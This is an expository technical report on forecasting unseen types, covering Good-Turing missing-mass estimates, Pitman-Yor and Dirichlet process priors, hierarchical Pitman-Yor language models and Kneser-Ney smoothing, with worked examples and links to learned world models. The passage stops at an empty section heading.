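# How Well Learned World Models Put Probability on Genuine Novelty

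## New types, unseen mass and world models

Predicting novelty means assigning probability to kinds of things that have not yet appeared in the data. Ecologists met this problem early because no survey catches every species, and linguists met it because no sample of text contains every word. It also matters for learned world models, which are neural networks that predict the next word, video frame or state of an environment, because people use them in situations that were absent from the training data. For simple kinds of data, probability theory gives an explicit answer to how much probability a forecast should assign to new types, and the networks' predictions can be compared with that answer.

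A light-trap at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England, caught 15,609 of the larger moths, belonging to 240 species. Past frequencies give a probability of zero that the next moth will belong to a new species, which is surely wrong. In *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, Good (1953) estimated this probability from the number of species caught exactly once. There were 35, and dividing 35 by 15,609 gives a chance of roughly one in 450. Good attached a standard error of 5 to the 35, but thought 8 might be safer.

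### Four things "novel" can mean

Every entry in the log is new in some way. Another moth of a common species is a new instance of a known type. A familiar species recorded for the first time in a given month is a new combination of known parts. A species absent from the log is a new type. If somebody changes the bulb and the lamp starts attracting different insects, the rules that generate the data have changed, even if the first moth to arrive is a common one.

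In this report, a *type* is a kind of thing, such as a word, species, class or situation, as opposed to one occurrence of it.

New combinations are the easiest kind of novelty to forecast well, because their parts provide information about the whole. The University of Pennsylvania's *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* gives the example of a rare string of letters, which is more likely to appear in future than a random scramble of the same letters, such as "tieegvl asnlhsge". A forecaster can estimate the difference by relating the probability of a long sequence to the probabilities of the shorter sequences inside it.

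Changed rules are harder to identify. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, work through CartPole, a standard simulated task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. In their scheme, a change in gravity or pushing force is novel, but a different starting position of the pole is not, because it is another draw from the same world. The agent observes only the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, so it can't measure gravity directly. The change shows up as a gap between the state the agent predicted and the state that followed, and Boult and colleagues measure novelty by the average size of that gap. They were surprised to find that reasonable changes to gravity or pushing force did not harm a near-optimal agent that kept using the old values, so a change of rules can show up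 in the prediction errors without affecting performance on the task.

### The answer depends on how finely one draws types

In another of Good's examples, 385 chess games from a 1951 magazine contained 174 different openings, 126 of which occurred once, so a player who had learnt all 174 would still meet an unfamiliar opening in about a third of future games. But Good had decided, arbitrarily by his own account, that two openings were the same only if the first six moves matched in order. Comparing fewer moves would merge some openings. Merging can turn two one-off openings into one opening seen twice, but it can never create a one-off, so a coarser scheme never raises the estimate.

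The probability of seeing a new word also depends on what counts as a different word. From a sample of 43,989 words of American newspaper English, Good's method estimates that the next word has about a 6.7 per cent chance of being new. Here "walk" and "walked" count as different words, though Good remarked that a count of word-roots would interest a linguist more. If the types were whole sentences, almost every sentence in tomorrow's newspaper would be new.

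No level of detail is uniquely correct for dividing things into types. Boult and colleagues make this choice part of their definition of a theory of novelty, which requires a measure of dissimilarity and a threshold below which two things count as the same. Both depend on the task. Any claim about how much novelty a model predicts is therefore incomplete without a definition of the types.

### Missing mass and the Good-Turing estimate

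The *sample* is the set of n observations in hand. The *missing mass* is the true total probability of all types absent from the sample. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the missing mass is the number of *singletons*, types that occur exactly once in the sample, divided by n. Good credited Alan Turing with the basic formula, and *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the work to their time at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s. Geneticists now use missing mass to decide how many more genomes they must sequence to account for a given share of human variation.

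Missing mass is the total probability of all unseen types, which is different from how many there are. Efron and Thisted (1976) counted 31,534 different words in Shakespeare's known works, 14,376 of them used only once, and estimated that he knew at least about 35,000 more. Tens of thousands of unseen words may together have very little probability if each is rare enough.

The estimate assumes that the sequence is *exchangeable*, meaning that its probability does not depend on the order of its items. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but a log of a car's journeys is not exchangeable if the first half covers summer and the second half covers winter.

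If observations are exchangeable, every item in the sample is equally likely to have arrived last. An item removed from the sample would be new to the rest exactly when it is a singleton, as Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*. The share of singletons among the observations is therefore the probability that the last item was new when it arrived, and the Good-Turing estimate uses this share as the probability that the next item will be new. Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, describes this procedure as leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests a predictor on each data point after removing that point from its data.

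A type with true probability p is absent from n independent draws with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so on average it contributes p(1 − p)ⁿ to the missing mass. It appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives its average contribution to the Good-Turing estimate, p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The two contributions differ only by a factor of 1 − p, so summed over all types, the estimate exceeds the missing mass slightly on average, by the sum of p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Feldman and colleagues show in one of their proofs that this sum is at most 1/n. The argument doesn't require knowing how many types exist or how their probabilities fall off.

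A walker records ten birds: four robins, two wrens, two blackbirds, one jay and one heron. The jay and the heron are singletons, so the estimated missing mass is 2/10, or 0.20. If the walker had recorded only "perching bird" or "water bird", the heron would be the only singleton and the estimate would drop to 0.10. If the type had also included the minute of the sighting, all ten entries would be singletons and the estimate would be 1.

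Ten observations are far too few for a reliable estimate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimator's worst-case mean squared error between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n. If that rate holds for a sample this small, the typical error in the worst case is about 0.25, which is larger than the estimate itself. Reducing that error to 0.01 takes about 6,200 observations.

Good's fuller formula, which also covers types already seen, does worse on the bird log. It estimates the total probability of all species seen r times as (r + 1)Nᵣ₊₁/n, where Nᵣ₊₁ is the number of species seen exactly r + 1 times. With raw counts, it assigns a probability of 0.4 to species seen exactly three times, although there are none, and zero to the robin. Good smoothed the counts first to avoid such results.

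The Good-Turing estimate works well with more data. In a population of 100 equally likely types, each type stays unseen through n draws with probability (1 − 1/100)ⁿ (Cui 2026, *The Statistical Compass*), so about 37 per cent of the probability is still missing after 100 draws. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) simulated this population and another in which the frequencies fall off geometrically. Averaged over 100 trials, the estimate stayed close to the true missing mass in both.

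Requiring exact matches is too strict for much of what world models predict. No two frames from a car's camera match pixel for pixel, so every frame would be a singleton. Feldman and colleagues show that the leave-one-out idea still works if "same" is replaced with "similar". Under any fixed rule for which items count as neighbours, the share of observations with no neighbour among the others estimates the chance that the next one will have no neighbour among those seen so far, with a mean squared error of order 1/n. Yi (2026), in *Good—Turing for neighborhoods*, answers a related question they left open about the chance of landing near an item seen exactly k times. Overlapping neighbourhoods do not increase the order of the error compared with the classical case.

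The similarity rule has to be fixed in advance, but people who work with neural networks usually learn theirs from data. Feldman and colleagues show the danger of this in a closely related problem. They use the sample to choose a region of interest, then count singletons only inside that region. The resulting estimate of the missing mass can be about 0.37 when the true value is zero.

### What a world model is

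A *world model* is a learned model that predicts the next observation or state from past observations and sometimes actions. Three kinds matter here, and they assign probability to unseen outcomes differently.

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in a fixed vocabulary a nonzero probability, and the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Any string that can be built from the vocabulary therefore has some probability, including a word someone coins next year. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats a base model, which has had only its initial training on a large body of text, as a probability distribution over text.

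A video model predicts coming frames from earlier ones. Some designs turn frames into tokens, so the arithmetic is the same as for text. Others refine noise into a picture. These produce samples readily, but one can usually only approximate the probability of a particular clip. With either design, types have to be kinds of scene or event, and a person or a classifier has to sort the clips into them.

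In an agent's latent dynamics model, one network, the encoder, compresses each observation into a short code called the latent state. Another network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the agent's action, so the agent can try out plans without acting. The model assigns probabilities to these codes, so if the encoder gives a moose and a cow the same code, the model has no separate probability for the moose, and no later calculation can recover one.

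A model's *new-type probability* is the probability it gives to the next observation being of a type not yet seen. None of these models has a single entry for "something new", so this probability is a sum over every outcome absent from the model's data. In practice, one estimates it by drawing many samples from the model and calculating the share that fall into unseen types.

### Amount and placement

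A forecast can be wrong about the total probability of new types or about how that probability is divided among them, and the evidence on world models has to cover both. The *amount* is right when the total probability the model gives to new types equals the missing mass, and the *placement* is right when the model divides that probability among unseen types in their true proportions.

Go back to the wood. Suppose that two species missing from the log live there, nuthatches making up 12 per cent of all sightings and owls 8 per cent, so that the missing mass really is 0.20. Penguins never appear. Four invented models might forecast the next bird like this:

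| Model | All new species | Nuthatch | Owl | Penguin | Amount | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0 | right | right |
| B | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 | right | wrong |
| C | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0 | wrong | right |
| D | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.018 | wrong | wrong |

When a nuthatch appears, models B and C look almost equally bad. B had given it a probability of 0.01 and C 0.012, or 6.6 and 6.4 bits of surprise, compared with 3.1 for model A. Rescaling would fix C, by giving ten times as much probability to everything new and a little less to everything old, but it would not help B. A low probability on one unfamiliar item therefore doesn't show the cause. This matters for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the task of deciding whether an input comes from outside a model's training distribution or classes, where such scores are natural to use.

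Counting singletons helps estimate only the total probability of unseen outcomes. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) notes that many existing results on missing mass concern this total, and instead seeks to bound the probability of each unseen outcome. *NOVA* (2026), a study of the limits of AI-driven discovery, encounters a similar limitation with generated outputs. Applied to a batch of a generator's outputs, the Good-Turing estimate gives an estimate of the chance that the next output will differ from all those in the batch. Because some new outputs will be invalid, this is only an upper bound on the chance of a valid new one. Model B would pass this kind of test even with penguins among its outputs.

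How well a model can distribute probability among unseen items depends on the subject. Spelling and grammar make some unseen strings far likelier than others, and a model can learn those patterns. But Kalai and colleagues point out that for each person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, and if the training data omit the date, a model can't infer it from other people's birthdays. A model could reserve exactly the right total probability for unseen birthday statements and still put nearly all of it on false ones.

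In the Pitman-Yor process, the prior that supplies the benchmark, the discount and concentration parameters control how much probability goes to new types, and a separate base distribution controls how that probability is distributed among them.

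## How the Pitman-Yor process predicts new types

The Pitman-Yor process is a prior over distributions: before any data arrive, it assigns probabilities to the different ways in which a population might be divided among types. Jim Pitman and Marc Yor described it in a 1997 paper, and Balocchi, Favaro and Naulet (2022), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems*, review its use for estimating what a sample has missed. Its forecasts need only the counts of the types already seen. If n observations contain K types, and type i has occurred nᵢ times, the probabilities for the next observation are:

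- a new type: (θ + dK)/(θ + n)
- type i again: (nᵢ − d)/(θ + n)

The discount d is at least 0 and less than 1, and the concentration θ must be greater than −d. The rule subtracts d from the count of each of the K seen types and adds the total, Kd, to the weight for new types, so the probabilities sum to one.

The walker's log from the previous section has ten sightings of five species. With d = 0.4 and θ = 0, values picked to suit this log, a new species has probability 0.4 × 5/10 = 0.20, which equals the Good-Turing estimate. The robin, seen four times, has probability 3.6/10 = 0.36, whereas Good's unsmoothed formula gave it zero. The wren and the blackbird have 0.16 each, and the jay and the heron 0.06 each.

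These numbers determine only how much novelty to expect. If the next bird is of a new species, that species is drawn from the base distribution, which the user chooses beforehand. The sightings don't change this distribution, so logging ten woodland birds doesn't raise the probability that the new species is an owl relative to the probability that it is a penguin.

Setting d = 0 gives the Dirichlet process, which Thomas Ferguson introduced in 1973. A new type then has probability θ/(θ + n) and a seen type has nᵢ/(θ + n), so the forecast does not depend on the number of types seen. De Blasi, Favaro and colleagues (2015), in *Are Gibbs-type priors the most natural generalization of the Dirichlet process?*, consider this too restrictive, because the number of types summarises how varied the sample is. They compare several priors, including a Dirichlet process with θ = 19.233 and a Pitman-Yor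 process with d = 0.73 and θ = 1, with parameters set so that 50 observations should contain 25 types on average. After 50 observations, the Dirichlet process gives a new type a probability of 0.28 whether the sample contains 15 types or 35, while the Pitman-Yor process gives 0.23 after 15 types and 0.52 after 35.

### Seating customers and breaking a stick

The rule is usually explained as the Chinese restaurant process, in which customers are observations and tables are types. The restaurant has unlimited tables, and the first customer sits anywhere. Each later customer joins table i with probability (nᵢ − d)/(θ + n), where nᵢ is the number of customers already there, or takes an empty table with probability (θ + dK)/(θ + n). The first customer at each table draws its dish from the base distribution, and everyone who joins later eats the same dish.

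When a customer opens a new table, the total weight rises by 1. The table gets 1 − d of this, and the remaining d is added to the weight for opening another new table. Each later customer at the table adds a full 1 to its weight. Popular tables therefore have more than a proportional share. With d = 0.5, a table of ten is 9.5/0.5 = 19 times as likely to get the next customer as a table of one. A high discount d produces many types seen only once and a few that dominate.

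The probability of a seating plan does not depend on the order in which customers arrive. For three customers, the sequence "new table, same table, new table" has probability (1 − d)/(θ + 1) × (θ + d)/(θ + 2). The sequence "new table, new table, join the second table" also leaves one pair and one person alone, and it has the same probability because the two numerators only swap places. This property, called exchangeability, is required if the forecasts are to come from a prior over fixed distributions.

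Stick-breaking constructs one of those distributions directly. It starts with a stick of length 1 and breaks off a random fraction. The length of that piece is the probability of one type, whose identity is drawn from the base distribution. It then breaks a random fraction off what remains for another type, and continues forever. The fraction at break i has a Beta distribution with parameters 1 − d and θ + id, so its average is (1 − d)/(1 + θ + (i − 1)d).

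With d = 0, the average fraction broken off is 1/(1 + θ) at every break, so the average remaining length shrinks geometrically. With d above 0, the average fraction gets smaller with each break, which leaves much more of the stick for rare types. For θ = 10, the average length remaining after 100 breaks is 0.00007 under the Dirichlet process (d = 0) and 0.17 with d = 0.5.

The difference shows in the tail of the distribution. Under a Pitman-Yor process with positive d, the probability of the jth most probable type falls roughly as j^(−1/d) for large j. With d = 0.5, a type whose rank is ten times higher in number is about a hundred times less probable.

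### How quickly new types accumulate

For the Dirichlet process, the expected number of types is the sum of the new-type probabilities at each step:

1 + θ/(θ + 1) + θ/(θ + 2) + … + θ/(θ + n − 1)

This is close to θ log(1 + n/θ), using natural logarithms, and grows like θ log n for large n. Each doubling of a large sample therefore adds about 0.69θ types.

In the Pitman-Yor process, each observation raises the number of types, K, by (θ + dK)/(θ + n) on average, and so raises θ + dK by d times that amount. Increasing θ + n by 1 per cent therefore increases θ + dK by about d per cent. This means that θ + dK grows as (θ + n)^d, so K grows as n^d. Doubling a large sample multiplies the number of types by 2^d, or about 1.41 when d = 0.5.

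A text's vocabulary grows more like a power of its length than like a logarithm, a pattern linguists call Heaps' law. Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2018), in *Assessing Language Models with Scaling Properties*, give this as one reason researchers brought the restaurant scheme into language modelling. They measured an exponent of 0.75 in wikitext-2, a standard collection of text, although its compilers had replaced the rarest words with a marker, which distorts the growth curve. An older scheme, the Simon process, introduces a new word with the same probability at every step, so its vocabulary grows in proportion to the text, whereas the Pitman-Yor rule allows that probability to fall. James (2023), in *Posterior distributions of Gibbs-type priors*, calls the Dirichlet process "wholly inadequate" for power-law data such as natural language.

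Growth is also less predictable under the Pitman-Yor process. Under the Dirichlet process, K divided by log n converges to θ in every run, whereas under the Pitman-Yor process with d above 0, K divided by n^d converges to a random value that differs between runs. Because early random draws have a lasting effect, two Pitman-Yor runs with identical parameters can have vocabulary sizes that differ by a constant factor no matter how large n gets.

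### Why the forecast approaches the Good-Turing estimate

The Good-Turing estimate uses the number of singletons (types seen exactly once), whereas the Pitman-Yor rule uses the total number of types. In a large sample from a Pitman-Yor process with positive d, the two give nearly the same probability of a new type, because the proportion of types that are singletons approaches d.

A short calculation shows why. When n is large, new types arrive at a rate of about dK/n per observation, and each arrival is a singleton. Singletons disappear when they recur, which each does with probability of about (1 − d)/n. Suppose singletons are a constant share c of the types. They must then grow at c times the rate at which types grow:

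c × dK/n = dK/n − cK(1 − d)/n

Cancelling K/n gives cd = d − c(1 − d), whose only solution is c = d. The Good-Turing estimate is therefore about dK/n. The Pitman-Yor forecast, (θ + dK)/(θ + n), approaches the same value when θ is small compared with both dK and n.

Favaro, Nipoti and Teh (2014), in *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics*, proved the general result that the share of types seen exactly r times approaches d(1 − d)(2 − d)…(r − 1 − d)/r!. With d = 0.5, 50 per cent of types are seen once, 12.5 per cent twice and 6.25 per cent three times. Good had left the choice of smoothing method partly to judgement, but for large samples the Pitman-Yor process amounts to one particular smoothing, which follows from the prior.

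The share of singletons therefore roughly estimates d. In the data from the previous section, it is 0.15 for the Rothamsted moths, 0.46 for Shakespeare's vocabulary and 0.72 for the chess openings. The last figure probably overestimates d, because the share exceeds d when the sample contains many types for its size. In a Dirichlet process, the number of singletons ends up fluctuating around θ while the number of types keeps rising, so the share falls towards zero.

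### A worked example with 300 types

Suppose 1,000 observations contain 300 types. Under a Pitman-Yor process with d = 0.5 and θ = 10, the probability that the next observation is a new type is (10 + 150)/1,010 = 0.158.

Fitting a Dirichlet process to the same data means finding the θ at which the expected number of types in 1,000 observations is 300. That θ is about 145, so the probability that the next observation is a new type is 145/1,145 = 0.127, fairly close to the Pitman-Yor forecast. Balocchi and colleagues give the posterior distribution of the missing mass as a Beta distribution with parameters θ + dK and n − dK. Its standard deviation here is 0.011 for the Pitman-Yor process and 0.010 for the Dirichlet process, so the two 95 per cent ranges overlap slightly, even when the parameters are treated as known.

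The forecasts separate as the sample grows. Favaro and colleagues give a formula for the new-type probability after m further, unobserved draws, and Contardi, Dolera and Favaro (2025), in *Gaussian credible intervals in Bayesian nonparametric estimation of the unseen*, give the matching formulas for the number of further types. Applied to this example, they yield:

| Observations | Types, Pitman-Yor | New-type probability, Pitman-Yor | Types, Dirichlet | New-type probability, Dirichlet |
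|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.158 | 300 | 0.127 |
| 10,000 | 988 | 0.050 | 616 | 0.014 |
| 100,000 | 3,165 | 0.0159 | 948 | 0.0014 |

By 100,000 observations, the new-type probabilities under the two priors differ by a factor of eleven, although both started from the same sample. With 3,165 types at that point, the basic rule gives (10 + 0.5 × 3,165)/100,010 = 0.0159, which matches the table.

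The round values of d and θ don't cause this gap from the Dirichlet figures. It widens slightly if d stays at 0.5 and θ is chosen by maximum likelihood. θ is then about 32, and the probability of a new type is 0.176 now and 0.018 at 100,000 observations.

The number of singletons does distinguish the priors at 1,000 observations. The fitted Dirichlet process implies about 127 of them. For a Pitman-Yor process with d = 0.5, the expected number of singletons given K types is exactly n(K − 1)/(2n − K − 1), which here is 176. That is well above the dK = 150 that the limiting share d would give, because 300 types is a lot for 1,000 observations. At 100,000 observations with 3,165 types, the same formula gives 1,607, within 2 per cent of dK. The full list of counts, unlike the totals 1,000 and 300 alone, therefore gives some evidence about which prior's forecasts to believe.

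The Pitman-Yor process divides the probability left for new types among individual unseen types through a fresh round of stick-breaking. Hashino and Tsukuda (2026), in *Estimating the Shannon Entropy Using the Pitman-Yor Process*, give the average probability of each unseen type in the order of that stick-breaking. With the values used here, the first unseen type has an average probability of about 0.0005, the same as a type seen once. The forecast of 0.158 is therefore spread over a great many rare types and does not allow for one common type that the sample missed.

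### Estimating the discount and the concentration

Statisticians usually take d and θ from the data in one of two ways. Empirical Bayes picks the values that give the observed counts the highest probability. Hierarchical Bayes puts a further prior on d and θ and averages over the values that remain plausible. Both start from the likelihood, which is the product of the seating probabilities for the whole sample:

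(θ + d)(θ + 2d)…(θ + (K − 1)d) / [(θ + 1)(θ + 2)…(θ + n − 1)]

We multiply this by a factor (1 − d)(2 − d)…(nᵢ − 1 − d) for each type seen more than once. These factors shrink as d rises, so a sample in which most types recur favours a low discount. When d = 0, the factors contain no unknown parameters, and the best θ depends only on n and K. That is why matching the expected number of types was enough to fit the Dirichlet process above.

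Contardi and colleagues fitted the Pitman-Yor process to simulated data of almost the same size as the worked example. Their 977 draws, generated with power-law frequencies, contained 300 types. The fit gave d = 0.54 and θ = 26.67, which implies a new-type probability of 0.188. For draws from a uniform distribution, the same procedure gave d = 0, so the fitted model was a Dirichlet process.

Large samples determine d but not θ. Balocchi and colleagues proved that the estimate of d converges to the right value if the true frequencies have a sufficiently regular power-law tail, even when no Pitman-Yor process generated them. The likelihood stays nearly flat in θ however much data arrives, because the limit of K/n^d is random. One long sequence gives only one value of that limit, and many values of θ could have produced it. Under hierarchical Bayes, the posterior for θ therefore still depends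 on its prior, even in large samples.

Uncertainty about θ affects the forecast mostly in small samples, where dK is also small. In the worked example, θ contributes 10 of the 160 in the numerator, and by 100,000 observations it contributes 10 of about 1,592.

Uncertainty about d is more serious, because d sets the exponent of growth. The posterior for d narrows at the rate n^(−d/2), so when d = 0.5, making it ten times narrower takes ten thousand times as much data. If the frequencies follow a power law only loosely, the centre of the posterior can also approach the true tail exponent arbitrarily slowly.

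The parameters d and θ can also be chosen without maximum likelihood. Hashino and Tsukuda want to estimate entropy, a measure of diversity, and don't claim that a Pitman-Yor process generated their data. They choose d and θ to minimise an upper bound on the cross-entropy between the true distribution and the forecast. Cross-entropy is the average surprise when the forecast is used to predict data from the true distribution. Two analysts using different methods can therefore report different discounts for the same sample without either being mistaken.

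### Which assumptions lead to these rules

The English mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed a rule for unforeseen types in 1838. It gives a seen type the probability (nᵢ + 1)/(n + K + 1) and a new type 1/(n + K + 1). For a given number of observations, the more types have appeared, the less probable a new one is, which is the reverse of the Pitman-Yor rule. De Morgan's rule also depends on the order of the observations. The sequence A, A, B has probability 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, while A, B, B has probability 1/3 × 2/5 = 2/15, although both contain one type seen twice and one seen once.

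An urn that Fred Hoppe described in 1984 avoids the problem. It starts with a black ball of weight θ. Each ball drawn goes back into the urn, along with a ball of a new colour if it was black or another ball of its own colour if it wasn't. The colours follow the Dirichlet process. They follow the Pitman-Yor process if each new colour instead starts with weight 1 − d and the remaining d is added to the black ball.

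An urn shows that a rule is consistent, but not why we should prefer it to other rules. In the 1920s, the English philosopher W. E. Johnson found a reason for the case where the list of types is known in advance. He assumed that the observations are exchangeable and that the probability of type i depends only on n and on nᵢ, the number of times that type has occurred. If the m types on the list are treated alike, that probability is (nᵢ + a)/(n + ma), where a is a positive constant. Statisticians call such assumptions "sufficientness" postulates because they specify which features of the sample are sufficient for the forecast.

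Johnson's rule leads to the Dirichlet process as the number of types on the list, m, goes to infinity with ma fixed at θ. In this limit, a goes to zero and the probability of a seen type tends to nᵢ/(n + θ). The m − K unseen types together have probability (m − K)a/(n + ma), which tends to θ/(n + θ).

Camerlenghi and Favaro (2021), in *On Johnson's "sufficientness" postulates for features-sampling models*, trace the later results for unlimited types. Each assumes exchangeable data and labels for the types that come independently from a base distribution and have no connection with how common the types are. The prior then follows from what the forecast may depend on:

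| Prior | New-type probability depends on | Probability of seen type i depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet process | n | n and nᵢ |
| Pitman-Yor process | n and K | n and nᵢ |
| Gibbs-type priors | n and K | n, K and nᵢ |

Eugenio Regazzini and Albert Lo proved the result for the Dirichlet process, Sandy Zabell proved the one for the Pitman-Yor process, and Sergio Bacallado and colleagues proved the one for the Gibbs-type family. Anyone who accepts the conditions in a given row can choose only the parameters and the base distribution.

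*Exchangeable Gibbs partitions and Stirling triangles* (Gnedin and Pitman, 2005) shows why these general conditions lead to the formula nᵢ − d. It considers models in which the probability of dividing a sample into groups is a product, with one factor for each group's size and one for n and K. Let r(j) be the weight for adding an item to a group of size j. The model for n items must agree with the model for n + 1 items after the last item is removed. For two groups of sizes i and j, this requires r(i) + r(j) to depend only on i + j. So r(1) + r(3) = 2r(2), and r(2) + r(4) = 2r(3). The weights therefore rise by equal steps and, apart from two limiting cases, can be rescaled to j − d, with the same discount d for every group size.

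Gibbs-type priors divide probability among the seen types in the same way but allow other rules for setting the total probability of new types. They include the Dirichlet and Pitman-Yor processes and the normalised generalised gamma process, whose new-type probability also rises with K but by a more complicated formula. James notes that these familiar processes are special cases in an infinite class and derives the posterior distributions for the whole class.

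The family also includes negative values of d, which suit populations with a finite number of types. If there are m types, θ equals m|d|, and the probability of a new type is proportional to m − K. Each discovery therefore lowers the chance of another, which reaches zero when all m types have appeared. This is Johnson's rule again, with a equal to |d|. When m is unknown, one can put a prior on it, and De Blasi and colleagues explain that every Gibbs-type prior with negative d is this model with some prior on m.

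No Gibbs-type prior with fixed parameters uses the number of singletons (types seen exactly once) to set the new-type probability. Two samples with the same n and K get the same forecast, even if one has many singletons and the other has hardly any. In practice, singletons affect the forecast through the estimate of d. De Blasi and colleagues point out that putting a prior on d takes the model outside the Gibbs-type family, and its new-type probability can then depend on all the counts. They regard forecasts that use every count as the most desirable in principle, but hard to calculate with and hard to specify sensibly.

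All these postulates assume that a type's label carries no information about its frequency, so the base distribution determines which label a new type gets. They also assume exchangeability, and the forecasts can fail badly when the data are not exchangeable.

### Letting one context borrow from another

A single restaurant is not enough to model language, because the next word depends on the words before it. But a separate Pitman-Yor process for each context would have too little data. *The Mechanism of Additive Composition* (Tian, Okazaki and Inui, 2015) illustrates the shortage with the 100-million-word British National Corpus. About 16,000 words occur more than 200 times, but only about 46,000 of the 256 million possible pairs of those words occur that often.

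*A Hierarchical Bayesian Language Model Based On Pitman-Yor Processes* (Teh, 2006) dealt with this by linking the contexts. The base distribution for words that follow "a cup of" is the distribution for words that follow "cup of". The base for that context is the distribution for words that follow "of", whose base is the overall distribution of words. The overall distribution has a uniform base over a fixed vocabulary. When a type is new in a narrow context, its identity comes from the next broader one, so the model now learns placement from data.

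In the restaurant picture, each context has its own restaurant. When a customer opens a table, the restaurant orders the dish by sending one customer to the restaurant for the shorter context, where the same seating rule applies. Because a shorter context can supply the same word twice, several tables may now serve the same dish. If a context has c observations at T tables, of which word w accounts for c_w observations at t_w tables, the probability of w comes next from two sources:

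(c_w − d·t_w)/(θ + c) + (θ + dT)/(θ + c) × (probability of w in the shorter context)

If a context has ten observations of four different words, with one table for each word, d = 0.75 and θ = 0, the weight passed to the shorter context is 0.75 × 4/10 = 0.30. If "door" has never followed this context but has probability 0.002 in the shorter one, its probability here is 0.30 × 0.002 = 0.0006. The total probability of words new to this context is a little under 0.30, because the shorter context also gives some probability to the four words already seen. In the hierarchical model, (θ + dT)/(θ + c) is the probability of a new table, so it is only an upper limit on the probability of a new type.

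Engineers had already derived nearly the same formula in a different way. Kneser-Ney smoothing, introduced in 1995, was among the best methods for models that predict a word from the previous few. Its interpolated version subtracts a fixed discount from every count and uses the total to weight the prediction from a shorter context. For that prediction, it counts how many different words each word has followed, not how often it followed them. "Francisco" may be frequent in a newspaper, but if it only follows "San", it is a poor guess after any other word.

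Teh (2006), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of Interpolated Kneser-Ney*, showed that these features follow from the hierarchical process under an approximation. If θ is zero and each word has only one table in each restaurant, so that t_w is 1 for every word already seen, the formula above becomes exactly interpolated Kneser-Ney. The one-table limit also explains the unusual way of counting, because each restaurant then sends only one customer per word to the shorter context. Fifty occurrences of "Francisco" after "San" contribute one observation there, while fifty of "door" after thirty different words contribute thirty. Teh also found that the full model predicted text better than interpolated Kneser-Ney when a better inference procedure replaced the approximation.

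The full model takes a lot of computation because nobody observes the tables, so a program has to infer the seating for every context. Huang and Renals (2010), in *Power Law Discounting for N-gram Language Models*, introduced an approximation that keeps the power law but needs only about as much computation as Kneser-Ney. They tested it on transcribing meetings.

The top of the hierarchy still needs a base distribution, and a uniform one over a fixed vocabulary gives no probability to words outside that vocabulary. Botha's *Probabilistic Modelling of Morphologically Rich Languages* (2014) addressed this for languages such as German, which forms compounds freely. *Regenschirmhersteller* (umbrella manufacturer) joins *Regenschirm* and *Hersteller*, and a text may contain both parts without containing the compound. Botha added a level to the hierarchical Pitman-Yor model that builds compounds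 from their parts. The model predicts the head of the compound, here *Hersteller*, from the surrounding sentence, and uses a separate language model for the words attached in front. An unseen compound of familiar parts therefore has a higher probability than an arbitrary string. The model also predicted text better than versions that treated every word as indivisible.

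## Where forecasts from counts of types fail

For some populations, no forecast based on counts of types is accurate. For others, the Pitman-Yor process forecasts poorly but the simpler Good-Turing estimate does not.

### No estimator works for every population

The error bounds given earlier for the Good-Turing estimate are absolute. If the missing mass is 0.001, an estimate of 0.002 is off by only 0.001, but anyone relying on it will expect twice as many new types as turn up. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no estimator has a percentage error that shrinks to zero for every distribution as the sample grows.

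Mossel and Ohannessian's proof starts from a population whose type probabilities halve each time: 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. They keep the first type and split each later one into a pair, giving a quarter of its probability to one member and three quarters to the other. Either member can get the larger share, so this produces a family of populations. If two of them differ at one pair, a sample containing every type before that pair, the pair's first member and nothing else could have come from either population, yet the missing mass is 7/5 as large in one as in the other. An estimator gives a single answer for this sample, so it must be wrong for at least one of them. By choosing the split that is worse for a given estimator at pair after pair, Mossel and Ohannessian build one distribution on which it fails at infinitely many sample sizes, even if the population is known to belong to this family.

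The theorem guarantees only a tiny failure, a relative error above one in 10,000 with a probability above one in 10,000. The Good-Turing estimate does much worse on the original halving population. The expected number of singletons stays near 1.4 however large the sample is, and about one sample in five has none. In those samples the estimate is zero, even though the missing mass is always positive.

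A power-law tail avoids this problem because singletons keep accumulating. The technical condition is regular variation, meaning that the number of types with probability above 1/u grows like u^d, apart from a factor that changes more slowly than any power of u. The number of singletons in n observations then grows roughly like n^d, and its random fluctuations become small by comparison. With d = 0.5, a hundred times as much data gives ten times as many singletons and cuts the relative error to about a third.

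Mossel and Ohannessian cite a more general theorem by Anna Ben-Hamou and colleagues, which shows that the relative error of the Good-Turing estimate approaches zero whenever the expected number of singletons grows without limit. This condition also holds for some distributions with tails lighter than a power law. The theorem gives no rate of convergence common to all the distributions it covers, and convergence can be arbitrarily slow for some of them.

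Forecasters can also estimate the missing mass accurately when tails are light, if they know enough about the tails' shape. When each probability is a constant fraction of the one before, they can estimate that fraction from the sample and use it to calculate the missing mass. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that this works. In both cases the accuracy depends on an assumption about unseen types. A Pitman-Yor process with positive d includes such an assumption, since its distributions have power-law tails.

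### When the prior is wrong

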